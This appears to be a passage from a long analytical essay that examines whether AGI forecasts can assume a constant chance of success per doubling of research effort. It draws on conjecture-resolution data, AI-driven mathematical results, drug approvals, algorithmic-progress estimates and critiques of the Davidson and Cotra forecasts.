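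Halpern called the report the most serious attempt he had seen to estimate when AGI will arrive, but he wouldn't bet money on its conclusions. His objection is more fundamental, because he was uncomfortable with using a single probability for this kind of uncertainty. A coin known to be fair has a 50% chance of landing heads, and a coin with a completely unknown bias also gets 50%, by symmetry, although people know far less about it. Davidson uses several priors but then averages them, which Halpern thought throws away the information about how little confidence anyone should have in the result.

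After ten heads in a row, the chance of heads is still 50% for the fair coin, but Laplace's rule gives 11 in 12 for the other. Similarly, a measured 5% chance per doubling would stay at 5% after 18 failures, while the 5% from the log-uniform prior would rise to about 52%. Davidson's framework allows for this difference, since its number of virtual successes sets how quickly the estimate changes.

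He preferred to keep a set of probability distributions, each with its own weight, and to choose the action with the smallest weighted regret in the worst case. Regret here means how much worse an action turns out than the best alternative. In his reply, Davidson accepted that averaging is right only for people who maximise expected value. He had started with the simplest standard approach, he explained, and comparing decision rules would have meant specifying possible actions and their payoffs. He also worked through an example:

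1. Investing in AI safety research is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away. Not investing is worth 1 either way.
2. Four of five equally weighted distributions imply that AGI is far away, and one implies that it is near.
3. The expected value of investing is 3/5, which is less than 1, so someone who maximises expected value doesn't invest.
4. Someone who invests when AGI is far away loses 1 compared with the best choice. Someone who doesn't invest when AGI is near loses 2. Minimising the worst regret therefore favours investing.

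Halpern's other complaint was about factors that nobody had thought of. Governments might turn against AI research, or one country might attack another to stop it from building AGI first, and either would change the chance of success from one year to the next. He also thought that forecasters should recalculate after each breakthrough if AGI needs several in sequence, and that the report gave this too little attention. Davidson agreed that he had probably missed some considerations and said readers should treat his results as one perspective among several.

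Halpern did not dispute the size of the estimate, and thought it was probably as reasonable as any other if the goal was a single figure. His objection is strongest where the choice of prior makes the most difference. A decision-maker learns more from "between 4% and 27% for the next doubling, depending on the upper limit" than from an average of the two.

### Is the constant chance a fact about AI research?

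In Cotton-Barratt's model, D is a fixed number (leaving aside whether it could change as understanding improves), so the true chance of success is 100% in the doubling that contains D and zero in every other. The forecaster assigns 5% to each doubling only because they don't know which one contains D.

Davidson takes a similar view of his own figures, which he describes as reasonable degrees of belief rather than objective chances. His model treats research as a series of attempts, but he argues in an appendix that this need not be literally true. He says a forecaster could drop the attempts and state a belief about how much effort AGI will take, but concedes that there would then be no particular reason to use his family of distributions.

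So two people can rightly give different chances to the same doubling of research. Someone who knows only the total effort and the lack of success might say 5%. Someone who knows that an essential component is still years away should say close to zero, and someone who has seen a system that nearly meets the definition should give a much higher chance. Cotton-Barratt makes this point about fusion. People understand fusion well enough to see that a solution isn't imminent, so they can be almost certain that another $100 today won't solve it today. He expects such knowledge to matter less when deciding whether a problem deserves more funding. But it matters a great deal when forecasting AGI over the next few doublings, and forecasters in 2026 know much more about AI systems than Davidson's isolated observer does.

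## How often have one-off breakthroughs arrived as effort grew?

Mathematicians have settled famous conjectures at a fairly steady yearly rate, even though there are now far more mathematicians. Either a constant chance of a solution per doubling of effort or a constant chance per year would produce this pattern. In 2026 AI systems began solving open problems so fast that a constant yearly chance no longer fits, and a constant chance per doubling fits only under some ways of counting the AI's work.

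### How long conjectures stay open

The most systematic data come from AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop. In 2014 its researchers collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when each was posed and when, if ever, it was settled. They updated the list in 2020. Bergal reports in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* that the share still open falls exponentially, with a half-life of 117 years.

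The researchers estimated the curve with a method from medical statistics that uses unfinished cases. A conjecture posed in 1970 and still open in 2020 counts as surviving for fifty years, then drops out of the calculation. Leaving out the open conjectures would have made mathematicians seem to resolve conjectures much faster than they do.

A half-life of 117 years means an open conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled each year, however old it is. Davidson uses this figure as one of four anchors for his starting estimate of the chance of AGI. He says it has the best data of the four but is the least informative, because he doubts that settling a conjecture is much like building AGI. His central figure is lower, at 1 in 300.

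Bergal lists several biases. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which would make the rate of solutions look too high. Some conjectures may become famous because they went unsolved for a long time, which would make the rate look too low. The last hundred years of the curve are also based on few conjectures.

### From years to doublings

A steady yearly rate can be turned into an argument for equal chances per doubling:

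1. An open conjecture has the same chance of being settled each year.
2. The number of mathematicians has grown exponentially, so their cumulative effort doubles at regular intervals.
3. Each doubling therefore contains the same number of years, and has the same chance of settling the conjecture.

If mathematical research grew by 4.3% a year, the rate Davidson uses for American research as a whole, cumulative effort would double every 16.5 years, and a given conjecture would have about a 9% chance of being settled during each doubling. If it grew by 2% a year, each doubling would take 35 years and the chance would be 19%. AI Impacts recorded dates but not effort, so its data can't show which growth rate is closer to the truth.

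The data count against one rival rule, that every mathematician-year has the same chance of success. Under that rule, if the number of mathematicians grew 4.3% a year, a conjecture would be 67 times as likely to be resolved in a given year as a century earlier. The curve shows no such acceleration.

The argument also depends on when the count of effort starts. If the count includes all earlier mathematics, doublings come at regular intervals. If it includes only work done since the conjecture was posed, the early doublings come very quickly, because the total starts at zero. Equal chances per doubling would then make a five-year-old conjecture about five times as likely to be settled in a given year as a hundred-year-old one. AI Impacts did not find this higher rate among young conjectures, but this is weak evidence, since a conjecture settled within five years seldom becomes famous enough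 to appear on Wikipedia.

### Why steady growth hides the difference

If effort grows at a steady rate, assuming an equal chance of a breakthrough each year gives the same forecast as assuming an equal chance with each doubling of effort. The forecasts differ only when that rate changes.

Suppose cumulative effort in a field has always doubled every 20 years, and each open problem has had a 0.5% chance of being solved each year. That is a 9.5% chance over 20 years, so the same history fits a rule that each doubling of effort brings a 9.5% chance. The table compares the two rules' predictions if growth continues, if the number of researchers stops growing, and if a surge multiplies cumulative effort by eight in two years.

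| What happens to effort | Period | Doublings of cumulative effort | Chance, if equal per year | Chance, if equal per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth continues | 20 years | 1 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Staff numbers freeze | 20 years | 0.76 | 9.5% | 7.3% |
| Effort surges | 2 years | 3 | 1.0% | 26% |

A freeze would be hard to learn from. With 100 open problems, one rule predicts nine or ten solutions and the other about seven, and luck could easily produce that gap. A surge would be much more informative, because one rule predicts a single solution and the other predicts 26.

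### The surge of 2026

Mathematics had a surge of resolved problems in 2026. In the LessWrong post *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been resolved. Thirty-two were resolved in the six months to early December, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. The 32 included the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November while working with unreleased Claude models.

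Ranking problems by mentions is sensible because a problem can reach the list without anybody solving it. But a solution prompts more papers about the problem, which could raise its rank if the count includes recent work, and AI companies probably aim their models at the problems people discuss most.

A constant yearly rate can't explain so many problems being solved at once. If each open problem has a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year, 100 problems should produce about one solution every 20 months, or 20 over the 34 years from 1992 to 2025, which is compatible with the record. The same rate predicts 0.3 solutions in six months, and there were 32. A solution to the Riemann hypothesis alone would not have been surprising, since Bernhard Riemann posed it in 1859 and the AI Impacts curve has 63% of conjectures settled by that age.

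Counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by trying many cases, made up a fifth of the AI results among djbinder's top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. So AI systems did not solve only the problems that yield to brute-force search.

### How much effort was it?

The chance of solving a problem might still be constant per doubling of cumulative effort if a surge in effort caused the surge in solutions. At a 9% chance per doubling, solving 32% of the problems would take about four doublings, so cumulative effort on them would have had to grow about sixteenfold in six months.

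The number of mathematicians didn't grow like that, so the AI systems would have had to supply the difference. The best evidence on how much they supplied concerns results that OpenAI released in October. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372. The model fully solved 63% of those 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. One result shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known the same for whole numbers since 1970.

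The average result took about three hours of computing. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that this used 1 to 20 million tokens (words or parts of words) and cost $100 to $1,000. Some results cost more. OpenAI says its partial result on the Riemann hypothesis did not come from the standard procedure.

For a famous problem on which mathematicians had already spent 1,000 researcher-years, the table compares some ways of converting AI work into researcher-years. It uses the upper ends of those estimates and a 9% chance per doubling.

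| What counts as effort | Researcher-years added | Doublings | Chance of a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing cost, at $100,000 per researcher-year | 0.01 | almost none | almost zero |
| Tokens, if a person thinks at one token per second | 2.8 | 0.004 | 0.04% |
| All AI research up to 2020 | 75,000 | 6.2 | 46% |
| Amount needed to match the 32 in 100 | 15,000 | 4 | 32% |

The doubling rule is almost as badly wrong as the yearly one when effort is measured in money or tokens. It would be right only if a few hours of computing were equivalent to 15,000 years of a mathematician's time.

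The third row uses the earlier illustration in which AI researchers had put in about 75,000 researcher-years by 2020. Including their work is reasonable, since the models wouldn't exist without it, and it gives a figure of the right size, but the timing is wrong. At 11% annual growth, AI researchers had already put in about 26,000 researcher-years by 2010. By the same arithmetic, that should have been enough to solve more than a third of these problems, but it solved hardly any.

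Another option is to count AI work by what it achieves. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano estimated that an expert might have needed a few months for each result in a 2025 project, while he and his AI-assisted colleagues got comparable results in a day or two. A forecaster could count that day or two as a few months of effort. Applied consistently, this method would preserve the doubling rule only by making it impossible to refute, because any burst of solutions would count as a burst of effort. It also wouldn't help with prediction, since nobody could know how much effort a new model represented until it had solved something.

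The October results also provide a test of the doubling rule. Three hours of computing should add many doublings to a problem few people have worked on and almost none to a famous one, so under the rule the famous problems should have been solved less often. Leech and colleagues count 90 of the 372 solved problems among the 500 most important open problems as ranked by ProofAtlas, a website that tracks mathematical results. That is 18% of the ranked problems, or more if OpenAI didn't try them all, compared with at most 8% of the other problems it tried.

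This comparison is rough. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by importance, based on language models' pairwise comparisons, and importance is only a loose guide to how much work people have done on a problem. OpenAI may also have spent more computing on the famous problems. Even so, the gap is in the opposite direction from what the rule predicts.

Most earlier announcements left out the failures, so they didn't allow this kind of calculation. In April 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao told Quanta Magazine that AI models were achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures." In August, OpenAI announced ten results on problems that had seen no progress on the main question for at least a decade, and said it had spent less than $2,000 on each. Willison (2026), a programmer, noted that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent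 $2,000 on without success. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that many mathematicians saw results like these as a phase transition in what AI could do in their field. They may well have been right, but the announcements don't show how often the attempts succeeded.

A forecaster who applies the doubling rule to AGI has the same problem measuring effort. Researcher-years were a workable measure while people did all the research. Once AI systems do a large share of it, the number of doublings between now and 2036 depends mostly on how the forecaster converts AI work into researcher-years, and the record in mathematics doesn't show what conversion rate to use.

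### New drugs and the problem of many targets

Drug approvals are one-off successes, and there are long records of both approvals and research spending. In 2012, Jack Scannell and colleagues described "Eroom's law" ("Moore" spelled backwards), the trend that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, a roughly 80-fold fall in total.

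Bloom and colleagues found a gentler decline with their wage-adjusted measure of research effort. Effort rose about ninefold between 1970 and 2015. Approvals per unit of effort had fallen about elevenfold by 2007, then recovered to about a fifth of their 1970 level by 2015. In 2020 Scannell and other co-authors reported that the decline in approvals per dollar had stopped around 2010 and begun to reverse. They attributed this partly to better evidence, often from genetics, about which biological targets cause a disease.

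For most of this period, drug companies won about the same number of approvals each year while their spending grew roughly exponentially. Each doubling of cumulative spending therefore brought a similar number of new drugs, which looks like good support for the idea that each doubling of effort is equally likely to produce a breakthrough.

One reason to be careful about comparing drug approvals with AGI is that a new drug usually has to improve on what doctors already prescribe. Scannell and colleagues called this the "better than the Beatles" problem, because songwriters would struggle if every new song had to beat the Beatles' whole catalogue. Drug approvals are therefore partly like the records in search models, whereas building the first AGI is more like passing a fixed threshold.

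The other reason is that the approvals are spread over a great many diseases, and a steady total can hide large changes in the chances for any one of them. Take 100 unsolved problems, half of them easy and half hard:

- During one doubling of effort, researchers solve 45 of the 50 easy problems and 5 of the 50 hard ones. They have solved half of the total.
- During the next doubling, they solve the 5 easy problems that are left and 20 of the 45 hard ones. They have again solved half of those remaining.

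The chance per doubling for a hard problem rose from 10% to 44%, while the chance calculated from the totals alone stayed at 50%. The steady curve for conjectures could hide a similar rise, since the easier ones leave the sample first.

Conversely, drug companies abandon diseases that look hopeless for ones that look promising, so approvals could continue at a steady pace while the chance of curing an abandoned disease stayed close to zero. Cotton-Barratt's law of logarithmic returns also describes totals across a field, so it has the same limitation.

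AI mathematics would allow a cleaner experiment. Someone could run the same model on the same 4,000 problems for three hours, then six, then twelve, and check whether it solves the same share of the remaining problems each time the hours double. The list of problems and the measure of effort would both stay the same, which never happens in the historical data. The result would still be only an average across problems.

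### How rare are sudden jumps?

AI Impacts has also searched the history of technology for sudden jumps, meaning advances that moved some measure forward by many years of progress at the earlier rate. It found ten that clearly amounted to more than a century of progress, and 53 others that were smaller or less certain. The ten include the first nuclear weapons, which had far more energy per kilogram than any earlier explosive, and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in 1919. Another was a ceramic, discovered in 1987, that conducts electricity without resistance at a much higher temperature than earlier materials.

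Ten such jumps is a small number for the whole history of technology, especially since AI Impacts searched for likely examples. Most measures of technology advance in steps much smaller than a century's worth of progress. This is mild evidence that people will see AGI approaching on some measure before anyone builds it, and therefore that extrapolating a trend may be a better guide than assuming a constant chance per doubling.

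The evidence is mild because a jump in a measure isn't the same as a threshold event. An invention can pass an important threshold through a long run of small improvements. The search also compared each advance with earlier progress per year, not with the amount of research behind it, so it can't show whether jumps became more or less frequent as cumulative effort doubled.

### Goals that nobody reached

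The anchor Davidson weights most heavily is the record of scientific fields that set out to build something ambitious. He lists 11 successes, in areas such as medicine, transport and energy, which took a median of 75 years. But he chose them because they succeeded, so the list leaves out goals that people pursued for decades and never reached.

The omission could greatly lower the estimated chance of success. Taken at face value, the list implies a 50% chance within 75 years. If it omits one goal that people pursued just as seriously but never reached for every success, the chance is 25%. If it omits three for every success, the chance is 12.5%.

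Davidson tries to correct for this bias. His optimistic reading of the record gives AGI a 50% chance within 50 years of effort, and his conservative reading gives his figure of 1 in 300 a year. He had to judge the size of the correction because he has no list of failures to calculate it from. Reviewers suggested adding ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the Moon. People have achieved only the last of these, though hardly any serious scientific field pursued them before the twentieth century.

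He also checks whether his method gives chances that are too high. Scientists in 2020 were trying to build about ten technologies that could transform society, and he expected them to complete fewer than 0.5 of these, on average, in ten years. If his method gave each of the ten a high yearly chance, it would predict far more upheaval than anyone has seen. He takes this to imply a yearly chance for AGI below 1 in 100, or below 1 in 300 on a stricter version of the check, though he has little confidence in the exact numbers.

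Another of his anchors starts from the rarity of inventions that transform work and society. He assumes there have been two so far, and that the chance of another in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. This gives an upper limit of about 1 in 130. The calculation can help estimate the chance, but it isn't evidence that breakthroughs arrive in proportion to progress, because it assumes they do.

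None of these anchors directly measures how much research a goal took, which is the quantity in the doubling rule. Davidson says that one could use data on how many researcher-years past milestones required to set the chance per 1% of extra research, but he leaves that for future work and converts his yearly figure instead. Ideally, the data would also include goals chosen before anyone knew which would succeed. For example, he suggests listing the technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter most in the twentieth century and checking how well his method would have forecast them.

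## Does the difficulty of AGI change as understanding improves?

The difficulty of AGI probably changes as understanding improves, but the chance of success per doubling of research can still be constant. If every doubling makes AGI easier by the same proportion, each doubling has the same chance of success, though a higher one than if the difficulty were fixed. If AGI gets easier in a few big jumps, the chance per doubling jumps too and is no longer constant.

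People use "difficulty" for three things that can change independently. The effort that AGI still requires falls when somebody finds a better method. Forecasters' beliefs about that effort can shift after a run of failures, even if the task hasn't changed. People can also make AGI easier or harder by redefining it, without doing any research. The earlier calculations let beliefs change but held the task and its definition fixed.

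### A threshold that moves steadily

Suppose AGI arrives when the level of technology, A = kR^m, reaches a difficulty threshold D. Now let D depend on how much research people have done:

D = D₀ × R^(−c)

D₀ is the starting threshold, and c sets how fast it moves. If c is 1, every doubling of cumulative effort halves the level of technology that AGI requires. If c is 0, the threshold doesn't change, and if c is negative, it rises.

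1. AGI arrives when kR^m reaches D₀ × R^(−c).
2. Multiplying both sides by R^c turns this into kR^(m + c) = D₀. The threshold is now fixed again, and the exponent on research is m + c instead of m.
3. On a scale of natural logarithms, each doubling of R therefore covers (m + c) × ln 2 of the distance to D₀.
4. If a forecaster has a log-uniform prior over D₀, with a width of W on the same scale, the chance that success comes in any one doubling, judged before work starts, is (m + c) × ln 2 / W.

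The table takes m as 1 and lets D₀ range over six orders of magnitude, which makes W about 13.8.

| c | Effect of one doubling of research on the threshold | Chance per doubling | Doublings needed to cover the whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 5% | 20 |
| 1 | halves it | 10% | 10 |
| −0.5 | raises it by 41% | 2.5% | 40 |

The form of Davidson's rule therefore still holds if the threshold moves steadily, and his numbers may hold too. He sets the chance per doubling from past technologies, which presumably also got easier as people understood them better, so his figure already includes an average amount of this effect. The effect would change his forecast only if the threshold for AGI moves unusually fast or slowly.

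Forecasters can count this effect twice, because the returns parameter φ covers part of it. When earlier discoveries help researchers to raise A, φ is higher, and so is m. The constant c covers discoveries that lower the threshold A has to reach. Whether a discovery counts towards φ or c depends on how A is measured. For example, a new training method might need half as much computation. If A is the amount of computation that developers can afford, the discovery halves the threshold. If A is "effective compute", meaning computation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, the discovery doubles A and leaves the threshold unchanged.

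If m and c are both 1 on the first scale, where φ is 0, then m is 2 on the effective scale, where φ is 0.5. Both scales give 10% per doubling. A forecaster who measured φ on the effective scale and then added a c of 1 for better methods would count those methods twice and wrongly get 15%.

### Sudden drops

A single discovery might instead cut the threshold a hundredfold. In the first row of the table, an ordinary doubling covers 5% of the range, while a hundredfold cut covers two of its six orders of magnitude, or 33%. If the discovery comes during the fifth doubling, that doubling has a 38% chance of reaching the threshold, judged in advance, and the doublings on either side have 5% each. If the first four doublings fail, the chance for the fifth rises to 48%.

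Ajeya Cotra allowed for both incremental and "breakthrough" progress in her 2020 forecast of transformative AI. Breakthrough progress takes the task from "astronomically large" or "impossible" to "broadly feasible". The passage appears in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's 2026 review of her forecast on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

Nobody knows when such a discovery will come. Suppose each doubling has a one-in-ten chance of producing one that cuts the threshold a thousandfold. That would cross half the range, so it adds an average of five percentage points to the chance of AGI in each doubling, bringing it to a constant 10%. But the chance is constant only because the forecaster assumed that breakthroughs arrive at a constant rate per doubling, and that assumption needs defending just as the similar one about AGI did. If early breakthroughs lead to new ideas that speed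 up later ones, the chance will rise.

### Impossible at first, then almost inevitable

The commenter who called Davidson's approach useless also objected that, for any specific invention, the earliest attempts have essentially no chance of success and later ones have little more. Once people understand the prerequisites, the commenter argued, success soon becomes almost inevitable.

The commenter's example was the light bulb. Thousands of inventors in ancient Greece could have worked for centuries without producing one. By the early nineteenth century, Humphry Davy could make electric light, but the materials were too expensive and didn't last. An inventor patented an incandescent lamp about forty years before Thomas Edison did, and by Edison's time there were dozens of working designs. Edison's lamp was cheap and durable enough for mass production, but it was an incremental improvement.

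Another commenter replied that Edison found his filament by trying thousands of plant materials. Carbonised cotton worked, and he might have tried it much earlier or given up before he reached it. Each account seems right about a different period. A constant chance of success per attempt fits Edison's search, which began after the prerequisites were in place, but not the centuries before. The critic accepted that the assumption could hold over short periods. In the formula, the threshold for a light bulb was out of reach until people understood electricity, and then it dropped.

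Davidson accepts that AGI was less likely to arrive in 1957 than in 1970. His main answer is the model mentioned earlier, in which AGI needs several parts, each with its own unknown difficulty. To get the chance of AGI within ten years, he multiplies the chances of finishing each part in that time. With two parts, each has about a 9% chance, so AGI has a 0.8% chance.

The table shows the first-year chances he chose for the parts so that AGI would always have about a 25% chance of arriving within a century. The last two columns show the results of applying his updating rule to each part.

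| Parts AGI requires | Chance of achieving each part in its first year | Chance of AGI within the first ten years | Chance of AGI by 2036, given none by 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 300 | 3% | 4% |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 0.8% | 5% |
| 3 | 1 in 60 | 0.3% | 6% |
| 5 | 1 in 30 | 0.1% | 6–7% |
| 10 | 1 in 17 | 0.007% | 6–7% |

With ten parts, early success is more than 400 times less likely than with one, yet the forecasts for 2036 differ by less than a factor of two. Davidson also simulated a version in which researchers must finish each step before starting the next, which keeps the chance low for longer. With ten steps, the yearly chance takes about fifty years to overtake that of the single-step model, and from then on the two stay within a factor of about two of each other.

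The agreement depends partly on holding the 25% chance over a century fixed. In one example, Davidson gets a much lower figure by starting from a 1 in 1,000 chance per year, assuming a hundred independent parts, and holding the chance over 500 years fixed instead. AGI then has almost no chance of arriving in the first century. He thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident of this, but reasonable to give it some weight.

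These models address only the first half of the objection. They make early success very unlikely but never make later success almost inevitable. With ten parts, the yearly chance climbs for decades and peaks at about 0.4%. The near-certainty in the light bulb story comes from knowing that the prerequisites were in place, and Davidson's isolated observer cannot know that.

Growth in the workforce can be a sign that the threshold has dropped, because people crowd into a field when success starts to look possible. Davidson admits that none of his researcher-year models uses this information. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that each doubling of research effort has a 10% chance of producing AGI or a 2% chance, which averages 6%. If a hiring boom is four times as likely in the first case, seeing one should raise the average to 8.4%. The forecaster would then assign a higher chance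 of AGI to a doubling during a boom than to one in a quiet period.

### How fast do computing requirements fall?

The computation needed to train an AI system to a given standard is the closest thing to a measured threshold in AI. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI retrained image-recognition systems dating from 2012 to 2019 and recorded how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the leading system of 2012, on the ImageNet test. The requirement fell 44-fold over those seven years, halving about every 16 months.

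Davidson used this result to compare research with computation. If the total number of researcher-years grew by 11% a year, it roughly doubled over those seven years, while the requirement halved about 5.5 times. He therefore assumed that one doubling of research is worth about five doublings of computation, and noted that the number might be higher because researchers also contribute in other ways, such as inventing new architectures.

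The table shows his estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036 when he counts increases in computation as attempts and starts from a 1 in 300 chance per year.

| Doublings of computation worth one doubling of research | Largest training run costs $100 million by 2036 | Largest training run costs $100 billion by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 22% |
| 5 | 7% | 13% |
| 10 | 4.4% | 8.1% |

The faster research reduces the need for computation, the lower his estimate. The ImageNet result gives only the ratio between the value of a doubling of research and the value of a doubling of computation. He has already fixed the value of a doubling of research by looking at other technologies, so a higher ratio means that each doubling of computation must be worth less. Someone who started from a fixed view of how much computation AGI needs would conclude instead that research is worth more.

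Estimated rates of algorithmic progress for language models are higher than the ImageNet rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three of them. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated how much training computation a language model needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) used the prices of openly available models and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. The third is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

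The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of AI, gives a much higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each score on a general index of model ability, MIRI tracks the models that reached that score with less training computation than any before them. It then averages the trends, using subjective weights.

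The last two columns of the table express these rates in the formula's terms, still assuming that cumulative research grows by 11% a year. The last column uses a log-uniform prior for AGI's computing requirement, ranging from 10^21 to 10^41 operations. Davidson bases the lower figure on running a system as powerful as a human brain for two weeks and the upper one on evolution.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in the requirement | Time to halve | c | Chance per doubling of research, from better methods alone |
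|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | 16 months | 5 | 8% |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8-fold | 8 months | 10 | 15% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 3-fold | 7½ months | 11 | 16% |
| Amodei | 4-fold | 6 months | 13 | 20% |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 2 months | 39 | 59% |

These chances are illustrations, not forecasts. They assume that the requirement for AGI falls as fast as the requirement for things AI can already do, and keeps falling. If the number of AI researchers has grown faster than 11% a year, as it probably has recently, c and the chances are smaller.

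The wide spread of estimates is itself a problem. Published estimates of the yearly fall in the computation needed for a given capability range from 3-fold to 60-fold, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain AI. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* favours a fall of several times a year, possibly tenfold or more, but says that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten. Measuring the yearly rise in capability for a fixed budget of computation doesn't narrow the range much. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) did this, and its estimates ran from 0.1 to 1.6 units on its scale.

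The 60-fold figure is probably too high for this purpose. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought it was an overestimate but that 3-fold was too low, because studies of basic training leave out later refinements and distillation. Distillation, which trains a model on the output of a stronger one, makes it possible to match an existing system with much less compute. It can't do the same for the first AGI, since there would be no AGI to copy.

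### A few discoveries that grow with scale

Even an accurate rate might not show how much research lowers the threshold. Training budgets have also grown exponentially, by about 4.1-fold a year for notable models, so the trend could reflect either. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) breaks the gains down into individual innovations and estimates how much each improves on an older type of network at different amounts of computation. It concludes that larger budgets may explain most of the measured progress, rather than a steady supply of new ideas.

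This is possible because some methods save a larger share of computation at larger scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that halves the computation needed for a small training run of about 10^15 operations, but cuts it a thousandfold at 10^25. Researchers discover the method once, but measure a larger gain from it each year as their budgets allow larger training runs.

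If most of the progress came about like this, it affects the chance per doubling in two ways. First, c for research is lower than in the table, because the table credits researchers with gains that came from bigger computers. Second, the threshold for AGI may have fallen in jumps while the measured requirements fell smoothly. If AGI would take 10^25 operations with the better method, discovering that method cut the requirement for AGI a thousandfold, although a small test run would have shown only a twofold gain. A smooth record of falling requirements is therefore weak evidence that the threshold for AGI is falling smoothly.

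### How Cotra's forecast went wrong

Cotra's 2020 report, Biological Anchors, is a test of how much the rate of improvement in methods matters. She took a weighted average of several estimates of the computation AGI would require, each based on a comparison with biology, such as the computation a human brain performs. She then projected how much computation developers could afford and how quickly better methods would reduce the requirement. Her central forecast fell in the 2050s, which Astral Codex Ten now considers about twenty years too late.

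She used the ImageNet result as her main evidence on methods but assumed slower progress. She reasoned that researchers had been optimising directly for a narrow test, which nobody could do for a transformative system that didn't exist yet. Such a system might also need progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and movement. She assumed that the requirement would halve every two to three and a half years, depending on the comparison, and could fall by only two to five orders of magnitude in total.

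Alexander compares this with estimates from a 2025 review by John Crox, based on data from 2020 to 2025. Cotra had expected methods to improve by about 30% a year, but they improved by about 200%. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Her underestimate of improvement in methods accounts for roughly three quarters of that gap on a log scale, and most of the rest comes from longer training runs, which she had left out.

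Alexander puts the distance from the systems of 2020 to AGI at about twelve orders of magnitude of effective compute. Covering it would take about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. Growth could be faster still. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computation behind the leading language models has been growing 5-fold a year, so effective compute would grow about 15-fold a year if methods improve 3-fold. At that rate, her limits of two to five orders of magnitude on improvement in methods would run out in roughly four to ten years, and a forecaster who kept them would have to assume that methods stop improving after that.

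Her starting estimates of the difficulty mattered much less. Alexander finds that keeping only the most plausible comparison, a human brain working on tasks of hours to days, barely changes the result. When Crox put the newer growth rates into a 2023 update of her model, the forecast date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. The original forecast failed mainly because it underestimated how quickly the difficulty would fall.

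Alexander explains the low ImageNet rate by arguing that progress is slow on easy tasks, where researchers have already found the simple improvements, and can be ten times faster on hard ones. Matching a 2012 image classifier had become an easy task. If he is right, forecasters who measure c on tasks that AI systems have already mastered will underestimate it for AGI. Cotra's argument for the opposite adjustment looked just as sensible in 2020.

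In the Astral Codex Ten comments, one reader suspected that social pressure had settled Cotra's answer in advance, and that she would have offset a higher rate of progress by adjusting something else. The reader noted that when Cotra moved her forecast to 2040 in 2022, she listed about five changes, none of which was simply a faster rate. Alexander replied that she had used the only study of its kind available, and that even rounding its result up would have left her forecast far too late. His second point is right, because with the unadjusted ImageNet rate, effective compute would have grown about 4.7-fold a year, less than half the observed figure.

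### Bad approach or hard problem?

Forecasters can also change their minds about how hard AGI is even if the actual difficulty stays the same. Under Davidson's rule, every failed attempt makes AGI look harder. But an attempt can fail because researchers chose a bad approach to a problem that isn't especially hard.

*Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models this ambiguity and gives AGI as an example, since developers may not know which architecture would work or at what scale. In the model, a problem is either easy or hard. A solver spends resources to come up with a new approach, which is either sound or flawed, and then decides how much effort to put into it. A sound approach eventually works, though it takes longer if the problem is hard, while a flawed one never does.

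In one of Wu's examples, the solver initially thinks that the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard and that any new approach has a 75% chance of being sound. A sound approach takes one unit of effort on average to solve a hard problem and half a unit to solve an easy one. The table covers a solver who keeps working on a single approach without success.

| Effort on the approach so far | Chance that the problem is hard | Chance that the approach is sound |
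|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75% |
| 1 | 60% | 43% |
| 2 | 57% | 19% |
| 3 | 53% | 7% |
| 5 | 51% | 1% |

At first, failure makes the problem look harder. After a while, the solver becomes almost sure that the approach was flawed. A flawed approach would have failed on an easy problem too, so the failure is almost no evidence about the difficulty, and the solver's belief about the difficulty drifts back towards where it started.

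What failure implies about difficulty therefore depends on how the effort was divided among approaches, as well as on the total. If the solver had split the same five units equally among five different approaches, the chance that the problem is hard would be 88% instead of 51%. Davidson's rule makes the same update in both cases because it counts only cumulative effort. A field that spent decades on one mistaken idea has learned much less about how hard its goal is than a field that tried many ideas and failed.

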